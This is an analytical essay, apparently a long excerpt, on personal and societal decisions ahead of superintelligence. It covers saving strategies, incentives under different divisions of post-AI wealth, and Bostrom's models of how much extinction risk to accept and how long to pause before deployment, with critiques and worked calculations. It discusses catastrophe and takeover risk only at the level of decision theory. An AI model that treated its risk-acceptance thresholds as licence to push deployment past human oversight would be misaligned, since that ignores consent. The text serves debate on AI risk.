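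Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that a fixed order of wealth would last. The first AIs might be so powerful and well-meaning that property no longer matters, though he doubts that companies would build an AI that follows its own moral judgement over their orders. He finds it more likely that governments will step in. Voters who now tolerate billionaires because capitalism makes the economy grow may not tolerate immortal ones who do no work. A tax that kept fortunes growing more slowly than the economy would eventually even out wealth.

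Alexander also points out how quickly a latecomer could become rich. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in the first year and the state pays everyone a *universal basic income* of $50,000. Someone who starts with nothing and invests half of that income has $25 million a year later. He will never be as rich as a person who started with a billion, but he won't lack anything. In that future, the woman's savings from before the event make her much richer but don't improve her life much.

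So savings seem most useful in a fairly narrow range of futures, where power is concentrated enough that billions of people can't vote themselves a share of the gains, but not so concentrated that someone can take hers. If power is widely spread, voters will probably share out the gains. If it is very concentrated, the few people who hold it may have no more reason to respect the $100,000 she put into an index fund than the claims of people who own nothing. But she has a better reason to save, which is that wages could stop years before any government agrees on a basic income. Khosla, for one, expects about five years of cost cutting before prices fall across the economy. Someone with three years' expenses in the bank is much better off during such a gap, and the long-run arguments about galaxies hardly affect this reason to save.

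What she should hold is less clear. Alexander prefers shares to bonds, because bonds pay a fixed sum however much the economy grows. He recommends index funds because he thinks picking AI companies is risky, since IBM and Yahoo didn't end up with the gains from computers and the internet. Things nobody can make more of, such as land on Earth and authentic old works of art, could become very valuable if the population grows and spreads into space. He is warier of cryptocurrency, because a superintelligence that wanted one would probably invent a better one. She also needs some money she can reach at once to cover a gap without wages, and a painting or a locked retirement account wouldn't provide that.

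In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander argues against spending the years before the event on getting rich. He is writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they will belong to a permanent underclass unless they make a fortune soon. He thinks rule by a few owners is a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes between extinction and plenty for everyone. Even in that case, he expects people to be fine, since some of the owners have promised to give away part of their wealth, and the poorest person might end up with a moon of her own.

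Alexander's second point is stronger. If these are the last years in which an ordinary person can become rich, they are also the last in which she can change anything, because people will generally pay someone who can change things. In that case, an agent who wants influence should use it now, while her work can still make a difference, rather than store it up as money. An agent with an impartial payoff has a further reason to act now, because a gift can make the event safer only if it comes beforehand. But the promise of a moon doesn't help someone whose wages stop next year. It depends on the generosity of people who would no longer need her, so it is a poor reason to spend her emergency savings.

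### What each way of dividing the future would reward

People who expect wealth to be divided in a particular way after the event will act on that expectation beforehand. Leaving aside what an aligned superintelligence might recommend, there are four main ways wealth could be divided, and each gives people different reasons to act now.

The first is to divide resources in proportion to what people already control, especially AI systems. This is roughly what happens if property rights continue, and it is what Maresca's households expect. It rewards people for getting hold of as much AI as they can, even when the same money and effort could have made the AI safer. If the owners turn out to be selfish or cruel, it also gives them most of the future.

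Dividing everything equally among those alive at the time removes the race for wealth, and some people defend it as what the present population would want. But it gives the living control over everyone born later. It also rewards people for increasing the number who share their ideals, by persuasion or by having more children, though this hardly matters if the event is only a few years away.

A third possibility is to let an AI with good values use the resources wherever they do the most good, with no special weight for people who are already alive. This seems to reward no particular behaviour beforehand. But if such an AI might decide that a person's atoms would do more good in another form, a selfish person has a strong reason to keep it from gaining power, or at least to enjoy herself before it does.

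The last option is to reward people in proportion to the good they did before the event. It looks like the best of the four for encouraging useful work, since a researcher who makes AI safer can expect to own more of the future. But it can also reward people for making everyone less safe.

Suppose an expected value maximiser can either go ahead with his own project or stand aside. If he goes ahead, there is a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that he saves the world. If he stands aside, there is an 85% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that someone else saves it. Everyone else should want him to stand aside, because with 8 billion people alive, going ahead causes 400 million more deaths in expectation. But if the saviour receives a thousand times an ordinary share, and he values each additional share equally, going ahead is worth 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 to him and standing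 aside is worth 0.15. He will prefer to go ahead whenever the saviour's reward is more than 1.5 times an ordinary share.

If someone's risky project kills everyone, nobody is left to punish him. His worst payoff is nothing, which is also what he gets if someone else's project kills him, so he gains from success and isn't penalised for the extra danger he creates. Taking resources away from people who gambled and won would help only if others could recognise the gamble afterwards, and often they couldn't. If his plan depended on an untested theory that happened to be true, it will look in hindsight as though it was always going to work.

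One remedy is to reward people for the good they could reasonably have expected to do, given the evidence they had. A would-be saviour who plainly should have stood aside would then get nothing for going ahead, even if he succeeded. This needs a judge who can reconstruct what he knew and how he should have weighed it. A superintelligence may be able to do that, but he would find its verdict hard to predict. A cruder remedy is to cap the reward. If he gets at most one and a half times as much as anyone else, he has nothing to gain by going ahead. But the cap may also deter an honest researcher who would have given up years of her life for a large share of the future.

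Any such reward has to be credible before the event, which is difficult to arrange because whoever controls the resources afterwards gains nothing by paying for good deeds already done. A researcher counting on gratitude should therefore discount it, as a saver would discount shares, for the chance that it never comes.

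## How much risk should the agent accept to bring the event about?

So far the agent has had to take the event as it came. But a patient can refuse a bypass operation, and an emigrant can stay at home. If going ahead kills the agent with probability c, it should go ahead when (1 − c) × V is greater than u, where u now stands for the value of a whole life without the event. The agent should therefore accept the risk if

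c < 1 − u/V

An emigrant whose life would be worth 60 at home and 100 abroad should accept up to a 40% chance of dying on the voyage.

Bostrom applies this reasoning to the launch of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building it, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other misfortunes already kill 170,000 people a day. He therefore compares a launch to surgery for a fatal condition rather than to the usual Russian roulette. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

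### Where the 97% comes from

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − c) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any c below about 97%. If c is 90%, for example, a person has nine chances in ten of dying at once, but her life expectancy is 140 years.

The general condition, which allows for better as well as longer lives, is

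x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom writes x for c, the chance that the launch kills everyone. The yearly death rate is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. A constant yearly death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m years, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Life is then worth q₀/m₀ without the event and q₁/m₁ after it, so Bostrom's formula is the rule 1 − u/V with u = q₀/m₀ and V = q₁/m₁.

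If later years are twice as good as present ones, the threshold rises from 97% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of the same quality, the threshold falls to 33%. If it makes life 10% better but no longer, the threshold is only 9%.

The threshold also depends on how the agent values distant years. In the table, life expectancy is again 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and quality of life is the same in both cases. The 97% is Bostrom's figure. The others are new calculations from his inputs, except that one row uses the bounded utility function from earlier.

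| How the agent values later years | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Diminishing marginal utility, with a curvature of 0.26 | 93% |
| Time preference of 1% a year | 69% |
| Bounded utility function | 58% |
| Time preference of 3% a year | 44% |

With time preference of 3% a year, a life with death rate m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) of today's years. The 40 expected years count as 18 and the 1,400 count as 33, so the later life is worth less than twice as much as the present one. (Whether it is rational to discount like this is a separate question.)

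Curvature measures how fast marginal utility falls. At a curvature of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health economics as a typical value, L years of life are worth L^0.74, so 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40. An agent with this curvature would still take large risks. It would refuse a coin flip between doubling its remaining life and dying at once, but would accept the gamble if its chance of winning were slightly above 60%.

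So accepting a 97% risk is right only for someone who values the thousandth year from now as much as the next one. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's facts but discounts the future at 3% a year should refuse a launch with a 50% risk.

### Is it worth waiting for a safer launch?

To work out how long people should wait for a safer launch, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers c by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the existing rate.

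Suppose the chance c that the launch kills the agent is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year lowers c by 5 percentage points. The agent has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half the time the launch would have killed it anyway, so this risk lowers its overall chance of survival by only about 1.25 points. It should wait. Once c has fallen to about 19%, another year would make the launch about 2 points safer, but the risk of dying during that year would lower the agent's chance of survival by about the same amount, so it should launch.

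Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that the agent should launch when the risk reaches

c* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

where g is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The starting risk affects how long the agent waits, but not the level of risk at which it stops waiting. If the risk starts below c*, the agent should launch at once.

The waiting times in this table come from the forum version of Bostrom's paper, with one correction. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, that version prints 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but his formula gives 31.4. The last column is calculated from the formula for c*.

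| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years | 93% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 99% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

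Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 99% a year, nearly all of it is gone after a year or so, so there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by 0.1% a year, most people alive now would die before waiting made much difference. The agent should wait longest at rates in between, when safety improves fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slowly to remove most of the risk soon.

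The results for slow progress are hard to accept. An agent that starts with a 95% risk falling by 1% a year should wait 31 years and then launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone. This follows if every year counts equally, because a 31% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 434 years. If the agent discounts the future by 3% a year, the wait in Bostrom's table rises to 93 years, by which time almost everyone now alive would be dead.

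In the model, the risk falls on schedule, so a recommended wait of three years becomes a wait of two after a year. One reader feared that people who reran the model each year would always get the same answer and never launch, but that would happen only if the risk stayed the same. Bostrom does mention a related danger, that the people in charge may always be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group could have its own reasons for delay.

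### Better lives and impatience

The better an agent expects life to be after the event, the sooner it should launch, but this effect soon levels off. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the agent has a time preference of 3%. According to the tables in Bostrom's forum version, the agent should wait 11.3 years if later life is no better than life now, 6.7 years if it is twice as good, and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. His formula gives 3.6 years even if later life is infinitely better.

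Once V is very large, increasing it further barely changes how much risk the agent should accept, because the agent already gives almost no weight to life before the event. It can only maximise its chance of reaching the later life, which depends on its death rate and on how quickly c falls. Increasing V affects neither.

Time preference can make the launch earlier or later. It delays the launch if life after a successful launch is longer but no better, because success then mostly adds distant centuries, which a discounting agent values less, while failure takes away the next few decades. In the same example, the wait rises from 9.4 years without time preference to 11.3 years at 3% and 12.5 years at 5%.

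If later life is also twice as good, the wait shortens from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 5.7 years at 5%, because an impatient agent wants the better years to start soon. Bostrom says that time preference brings the launch forward when the difference in quality is large enough. His formula implies that q₁/q₀ has to be above

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/g

This is only 1.23 if the risk falls by 10% a year, but 3.4 if it falls by 1%. So when safety improves slowly, an impatient agent should still wait longer even if later life will be twice as good.

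### Pausing at the right moment

A fixed yearly rate of safety progress is a crude assumption, because researchers can probably learn more about a dangerous system once they have it to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. With a time preference of 3%, diminishing marginal utility and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is under four months.

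If the agent can also speed up the first stage and the starting risk is 20%, it does best to skip the five years, build AGI at once, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on his assumption that safety research will progress rapidly once the system exists. If researchers learn little more from the real system than from weaker ones, building it early only makes the danger arrive sooner.

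Launching based on test results can be better than launching on any fixed date. In a version of the model where nobody knows the true risk, a system with a risk of 30% fails each test 30% of the time. The agent launches sooner after a run of passes and waits longer after failures. In some scenarios tests lengthen the average wait and lower the average risk at launch, and in others they shorten the wait and raise the risk, but expected utility rises in all of them. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

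Nobody fully controls the date either. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again later. Research could move to more secretive or less careful groups. Computing power could accumulate during the pause, making progress more explosive when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to work on safety, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But it gives safety researchers only as long as the lead lasts, which he puts at a few months at present. A pause may still be a good idea, but an agent should compare only the dates it can realistically bring about.

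### Who should want an earlier date?

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and every year of life counts equally, then by the formula for c*, someone with a life expectancy of 5 years should accept a risk of up to 65%, and so should want the launch now. Someone with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years, until the risk is 19%, and someone with 60 years left should wait 12.7 years, until it is 13%. The real gap between young and old is wider, because the formula assumes a constant death rate and young people's death rates stay low for decades.

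Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people should also want earlier dates than comfortable people, because they have less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society moves earlier too. However, it would move later on the view that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little, because old people would then gain little from a launch, while young people would risk missing years they could otherwise expect.

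Bostrom rejects this view, because people who don't want to live to 120 are usually imagining more years of frailty. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. So very old people often value their remaining time highly, even when ill.

The woman of 40 is close to the average case. But if her father is 80 and her daughter is 10, self-interest favours an early launch for him and a late one for the girl. He may prefer to wait for his granddaughter's sake, and she may want him to have his chance, but Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out across a population. No date is best for all three, and the calculation so far doesn't determine who should choose.

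### Whose risk is it to take?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's silence about consent shocking. He thinks a solid majority of people on Earth should agree to superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He also objects that Bostrom's paper puts well-being before people's actual preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

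Bostrom had heard similar complaints from forum readers. One said the surgery comparison leaves the patient no say and hands the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to help him choose. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people might nudge it.

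This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about preferences. Utilities come from choices between gambles, so someone who understands the offer and still refuses a 1% risk of death for 1,000 years of life values that life at less than 1.02 times her present one. The 97% threshold is therefore wrong for her. Some people who refuse may not believe the offer, or may be imagining a thousand years of old age. Others may refuse because the gamble would kill everyone else too, which is a good reason but concerns other people's lives rather than their own.

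Another reader's objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. Yet nearly everyone would think even the second plan monstrous.

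Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and diminishing marginal utility, among other things. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology go ahead, and that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes.

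A reader objected that even the better models accept high risks. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the agent launches when the risk reaches 32%. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should be indifferent between a 32% chance that everyone dies and a plan that kills a random 32% of people, because its own risk is the same. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to apply a threshold for selfish choices to decisions made on behalf of everyone, though it doesn't show an error in the arithmetic.

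### Other ways to live longer

In the simple model, the agent either dies early from ordinary causes or gambles on superintelligence. Several readers objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years by other means. Its life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 30%, the highest acceptable risk is 68%.

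According to Bostrom, if people became confident that a breakthrough would cut the death rate from ageing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk to themselves than they now face in waiting ten. He also considers a case where the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists. In one scenario with a starting risk of 95% and a time preference of 3%, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 24.7.

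His critics accept this but want to know how likely the breakthrough is, and he gives no figure. He replied in the comments that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He also thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. The probability may matter more than anything else in the model for a girl of 10, but it hardly matters for a man of 80, because such treatments would probably come too late for him.

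Some readers also objected that a launch could bring something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the hoped-for years are good. The agent then needs an equal chance of the good years just to offset the bad ones, so the highest acceptable risk of death falls by twice the chance of the bad future, from 97% to 87%.

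### Counting people who don't exist yet

An agent with an impartial payoff loses much less by waiting. With a delay, some people alive today miss their chance of a very long life, but humanity keeps its future unless something else destroys it first. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best from an impartial point of view if they lower the risk of extinction.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of catastrophe from other causes, which builds up for as long as humanity waits, with the one-time risk of launching AGI. As Bostrom summarises the result, humanity should launch when the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly risk from other causes.

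Suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from launching falls by 10% a year. Humanity should then launch once the risk from launching has fallen to 0.9%, while the average selfish person in Bostrom's model should launch at 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait 29 years and the selfish person eight months. The answers differ so much because a person's yearly risk of death is 2.5%, 25 times humanity's.

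An impartial agent should still accept some risk. If other causes have a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity each year, then by the same calculation the agent should launch at a 4.5% risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he warned that any such estimate is very speculative.

Most people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly impartial. One forum reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait 19.6 years, compared with 9.4 years for selfish people. The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%, so even a modest concern for future people cuts the acceptable risk by about two-thirds.

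Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse a person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complete view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend much less on preventing climate change than on the comfort of people alive now. This seems right as a description of governments. But a government that cares more about its present citizens can still care whether there are any future ones, while the simple model gives no weight to whether future people exist.

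Growiec and Prettner judge their scenarios by overall welfare and are much more cautious than Bostrom. They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending on AI safety. In some cases, the representative person in their analysis would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

The acceptable risk varies greatly with what the event is expected to bring. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction. The risk worth taking depends heavily on how fast the marginal utility of consumption falls, and it is much larger if AI also lowers death rates. A comfortable person has little reason to risk her life to become richer, but she may have reason to risk it for many more years of life. Anyone who quotes a high risk threshold should therefore say whether the expected payoff is wealth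 or longer life.

The gap between selfish and impartial thresholds can also make safety research backfire. Binder notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a selfish developer will launch at any risk below 19%, but his system's risk is stuck at 30%. If nothing changes, a more careful group will get its own risk down to 1% and launch first. But if that group publishes a method that halves everyone's risk, his falls to 15% and he launches at once, so humanity faces a risk of 15% instead of 1%.

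## What if the chance of survival is itself unknown?

So far, we have assumed that the woman of 40 knows s, her chance of surviving the event. In practice, one forecast may put it at 90% and another at 10%, and she may have no good way to tell which to believe. Is it still useful for her to calculate expected values when she doesn't know s?

An expected value maximiser can reply that she only needs an average. Suppose she finds the two forecasts equally believable and is thinking of saving some money, which would add 2 to V. If the hopeful forecast is right, saving is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and if the gloomy one is right, it is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The average is 1, exactly what saving would be worth if she knew that s was 50%. In general, if pᵢ is the probability that forecast i is right and V is the same under every forecast,

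Σ pᵢ × sᵢ × V = (Σ pᵢ × sᵢ) × V

She therefore needs only the average of s, and she doesn't need even that if her options differ only in what they bring her after the event. The reply works only for a single choice whose payoff doesn't depend on which forecast is right. It fails when a yearly risk builds up over a long time, or when she can learn more before choosing.

### How far apart are the estimates?

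Estimates of the danger from superintelligence range from almost 0 to almost 1. In Gooen's model, a person has almost no chance of surviving in the futures it covers, while the average expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave about even odds of a good outcome. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 as though humanity's chance of survival rounded to zero, and one reader who disagreed with him put it at about 30%. Dates also vary, from 2030 in Musk's forecast to several decades away, as Zerner's first estimate implies.

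The table shows how such disagreements affect s. It uses the earlier formula, s = λ/(λ + m) × (1 − c), for someone with a constant 1% yearly risk of death.

| Average wait for the event | c = 5% | c = 50% | c = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 25 years | 76% | 40% | 4% |
| 100 years | 48% | 25% | 2.5% |

Changing the wait from 10 years to 100 roughly halves s, but changing c from 5% to 95% divides it by 19. How dangerous the event is therefore matters far more to this person than when it happens.

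When estimates are this far apart, the high ones account for nearly all of the average. If she gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts s at 0.5% and one who puts it at 50%, her average is about 25%, and 99% of that comes from the optimist. Her average hardly changes if the pessimist lowers his figure to 0.1%, but it falls to about 5% if she decides that the optimist has only a one in ten chance of being right.

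### When survival and the payoff go together

The circumstances that make the event dangerous may also affect what it brings. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the safer world, AI turns out to be fairly weak, so s is 0.9 but V is only 10. In the dangerous world, AI is extremely powerful, so s is 0.1 and V is 100. The expected payoff is

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5

If she instead multiplies the average s (0.5) by the average V (55), she gets 27.5. This is nearly three times the correct value because it partly combines the safer world's survival chance with the dangerous world's payoff, which never occur together.

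The general rule is

E(s × V) = E(s) × E(V) + Cov(s, V)

where E means the average over possible worlds. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if s and V tend to be high in the same worlds and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Here it is −18.

The error can also go the other way. If the safer world had the payoff of 100 and the dangerous world the payoff of 10, the correct figure would be 45.5 and she would underestimate it. MacAskill's well-run world, which has both a lower risk of catastrophe and a better future, is an example. She has to ask what would make the event safe, and whether the same thing would make life afterwards better or worse.

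The formula u + s × V still works if V is the payoff she can expect *given that she survives*. In the original example, V is 9.5/0.5 = 19, not 55, because most of the worlds in which she survives are the safer ones, where the payoff is small.

The two parts of s, r and c, can be correlated in the same way, since delay tends to lower both. Suppose an early event would give r = 0.95 and c = 0.8, a late one would give r = 0.6 and c = 0.1, and the two are equally likely. Her chance of survival is then 0.19 if the event is early and 0.54 if it is late, for an average of 0.365. Averaging r and c separately before combining them would give 0.43.

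### Which world should she plan for?

When she chooses between payoffs that she will receive only if she survives, she should weight each world by its probability multiplied by her chance of survival there:

wᵢ = pᵢ × sᵢ / Σ (pⱼ × sⱼ)

In the example, the safer world gets 0.45/0.50, or 90%, of the weight, though the two worlds are equally likely. Suppose she can learn either a skill that would add 4 to V only in the safer world or one that would add 20 only in the dangerous world. The first is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8. The second is worth only 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1, because in the dangerous world she will probably die before using it. She should therefore learn the first, although she would choose the second if she weighted the worlds equally.

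These weights are also the probabilities she should assign after the event if she survives and learns nothing else. She should then be 90% sure that she was in the safer world. She can use the weights in advance for this choice because the choice makes no difference to her if she dies.

Miller and Turchin point out that a long-term investment pays its owner only if humanity survives, so a saver who has no idea how survival would come about can hardly choose a good one. In their example, pessimists about AI may be wrong because AI reaches human level in only some important areas. If instead the pessimists are right about how powerful AI becomes and humanity survives by luck, shares in a company such as Microsoft would bring the highest returns. Suppose the saver thinks the pessimists have an 80% chance of being right, and that she has a 1% chance of surviving if they are right and a 95% chance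 if they are wrong. The worlds in which they are wrong then account for 96% of her chance of surviving. She should therefore choose investments mainly for a future in which AI proved less capable than expected, even though she thinks that future unlikely.

Survival weights don't apply to what she enjoys before the event, and in general they are also wrong for effort meant to raise her chance of survival. That effort is worth

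Σ pᵢ × Δsᵢ × Vᵢ

where Δsᵢ is how much it raises s in world i. The level of s doesn't appear. Suppose V is 50 in both worlds, and she can support research that would raise s by five percentage points in the safer world or different research that would do so in the dangerous one. Each is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.25. Survival weights would make the research for the safer world look nine times as valuable. They give little weight to the cases in which she would otherwise have died, and those are the cases in which the research does its good. The dangerous world may deserve most of her effort, because s can rise there by up to 90 points and in the safer world by only 10.

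Ordinary health precautions are different again, because they raise s by less when the event is more dangerous. So when she decides how much effort to put into her health, she should think mainly about worlds where the event is survivable, but when she decides whether to help make the event safer, she should think about worlds where it isn't.

### Why the discount rate falls with distance

Suppose an agent's chance of losing a later payoff, through death or otherwise, is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. Because a yearly risk compounds over time, the agent should average the two chances of surviving to each date, as the table does, rather than use the average risk of 5.5% for every date.

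| Years ahead | Survival if the rate is 1% | Survival if the rate is 10% | Average survival | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 95% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.7% | 31% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.005% | 18% | 1.7% |

At a constant 5.5%, the agent's chance of surviving fifty years would be only 6%, about a fifth of the true figure. The equivalent rate falls because an agent facing a 10% yearly risk is almost certain to have died by then, so in nearly all the cases where the agent is still alive, the risk was 1%.

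In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman proved the general result for interest rates. He asked how to value benefits that arrive centuries from now, such as a milder climate, when nobody knows what return capital will earn by then. His answer was to average the discount factors rather than the rates themselves. A discount factor is what a later dollar is worth today under a given rate. Each possible rate then counts in proportion to its probability times its discount factor. As the benefits move further into the future, the lowest possible rate gets nearly all the weight, so the combined rate approaches it. The discount factor plays the same role here as s does in the survival weights.

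A very distant payoff is still worth much less than a near one. In the table, the agent has only an 18% chance of collecting a payoff due in a hundred years. But delaying that payoff by another ten years would reduce its expected value by only about a tenth, whereas delaying an immediate payoff by ten years would reduce its expected value by more than a third. Weitzman makes the same distinction for climate policy.

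The result also requires the unknown rate to persist. If a new coin toss set the rate at 1% or 10% each year, the agent would learn nothing by surviving, and the equivalent rate would stay at 5.4%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect, and concludes that the distant future should be discounted at lower rates than today's when future rates are uncertain and persistent. Britain and France already apply this idea by using lower discount rates for more distant years, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer discuss whether the United States should do the same.

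For someone who hopes to live for centuries after the event, it matters a great deal whether she averages the possible life expectancies or the possible death rates. Suppose her death rate afterwards is equally likely to be 1 in 40 a year or Bostrom's 1 in 1,400. Her life expectancy is then 720 years, the average of 40 and 1,400. If she averages the death rates first, she gets 78 years.

Biologists reached the same mathematics by another route. Animals and people often seem very impatient about short delays and much less impatient about long ones. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, explains this pattern by a risk of losing the reward that is constant but unknown. Write h for the hazard rate and f(h) for how likely each value is. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's result, an exact hyperbola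 appears when

∫ f(h) × e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + kt)

This holds if h has an exponential distribution with mean k, so low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are rare. With k at 5% a year, the chance of still getting the reward is 67% after ten years and 29% after fifty. If the hazard were known to be 5% a year, these chances would be 61% and 8%.

### Will she keep to her plan?

Discount rates that are lower for more distant payoffs are often criticised because they can lead people to make plans and then abandon them for no good reason. Suppose the woman of 40 can have 100 units in ten years or 120 in fifteen, and her yearly risk of losing either is again 1% or 10%. The 100 is worth 63.6 today and the 120 is worth 65.0, so she plans to wait for the 120. If she could instead have 100 now or 120 in five years, she would take the 100, since the 120 would be worth only 93.5. Will she change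 her mind in ten years, when she faces that same choice?

She will keep to her plan if she has learned from those ten years. Surviving them is evidence that her risk is low, and it raises the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 71%. Her chance of surviving another five years is now 85%, so the 120 has an expected value of 102, which is more than the 100. If she forgot the evidence and went back to 50%, she would take the 100 and regret having made the plan.

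Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves this in general. An agent who correctly updates her beliefs about her own survival will keep to her plans if and only if her pure time preference is constant, whatever the pattern of mortality. But Halevy notes that Weitzman's framework leads to inconsistent choices when the discount rate itself is constant but unknown. The cases differ because she learns something about how dangerous her life is by surviving for ten years, but nothing about how much she should care about the distant future. This is a further reason to be wary of Gooen's revised estimate, which rests on a guess about how much to care about the distant future.

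So unknown risk doesn't explain the most familiar cases of people changing their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* gives the example of someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on tax forms on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April. When April comes, he puts them off. On Sozou's theory, he should have become more determined to do them on the 1st, because each week that Congress doesn't abolish the tax makes it more likely that he will have to do the forms eventually.

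Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, based on uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush whose fruit has more calories but will probably ripen later. It starts with the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As the days pass and they don't, the chance of that shrinks, and at some point the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. Someone who gives up present goods for an event that "could come any day" is in a similar position. If she did so partly because it might come early, she may be right to change her plan when it doesn't, even though her preferences haven't changed.

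A long wait should also change her beliefs about the event itself. Suppose its hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. At first she can expect to wait 55 years, the average of 100 and 10. After twenty years without the event, the lower rate is 86% likely, and she should expect to wait another 87 years. With a constant 1% annual risk of death, her chance of living to see it falls from 70% to 56%.

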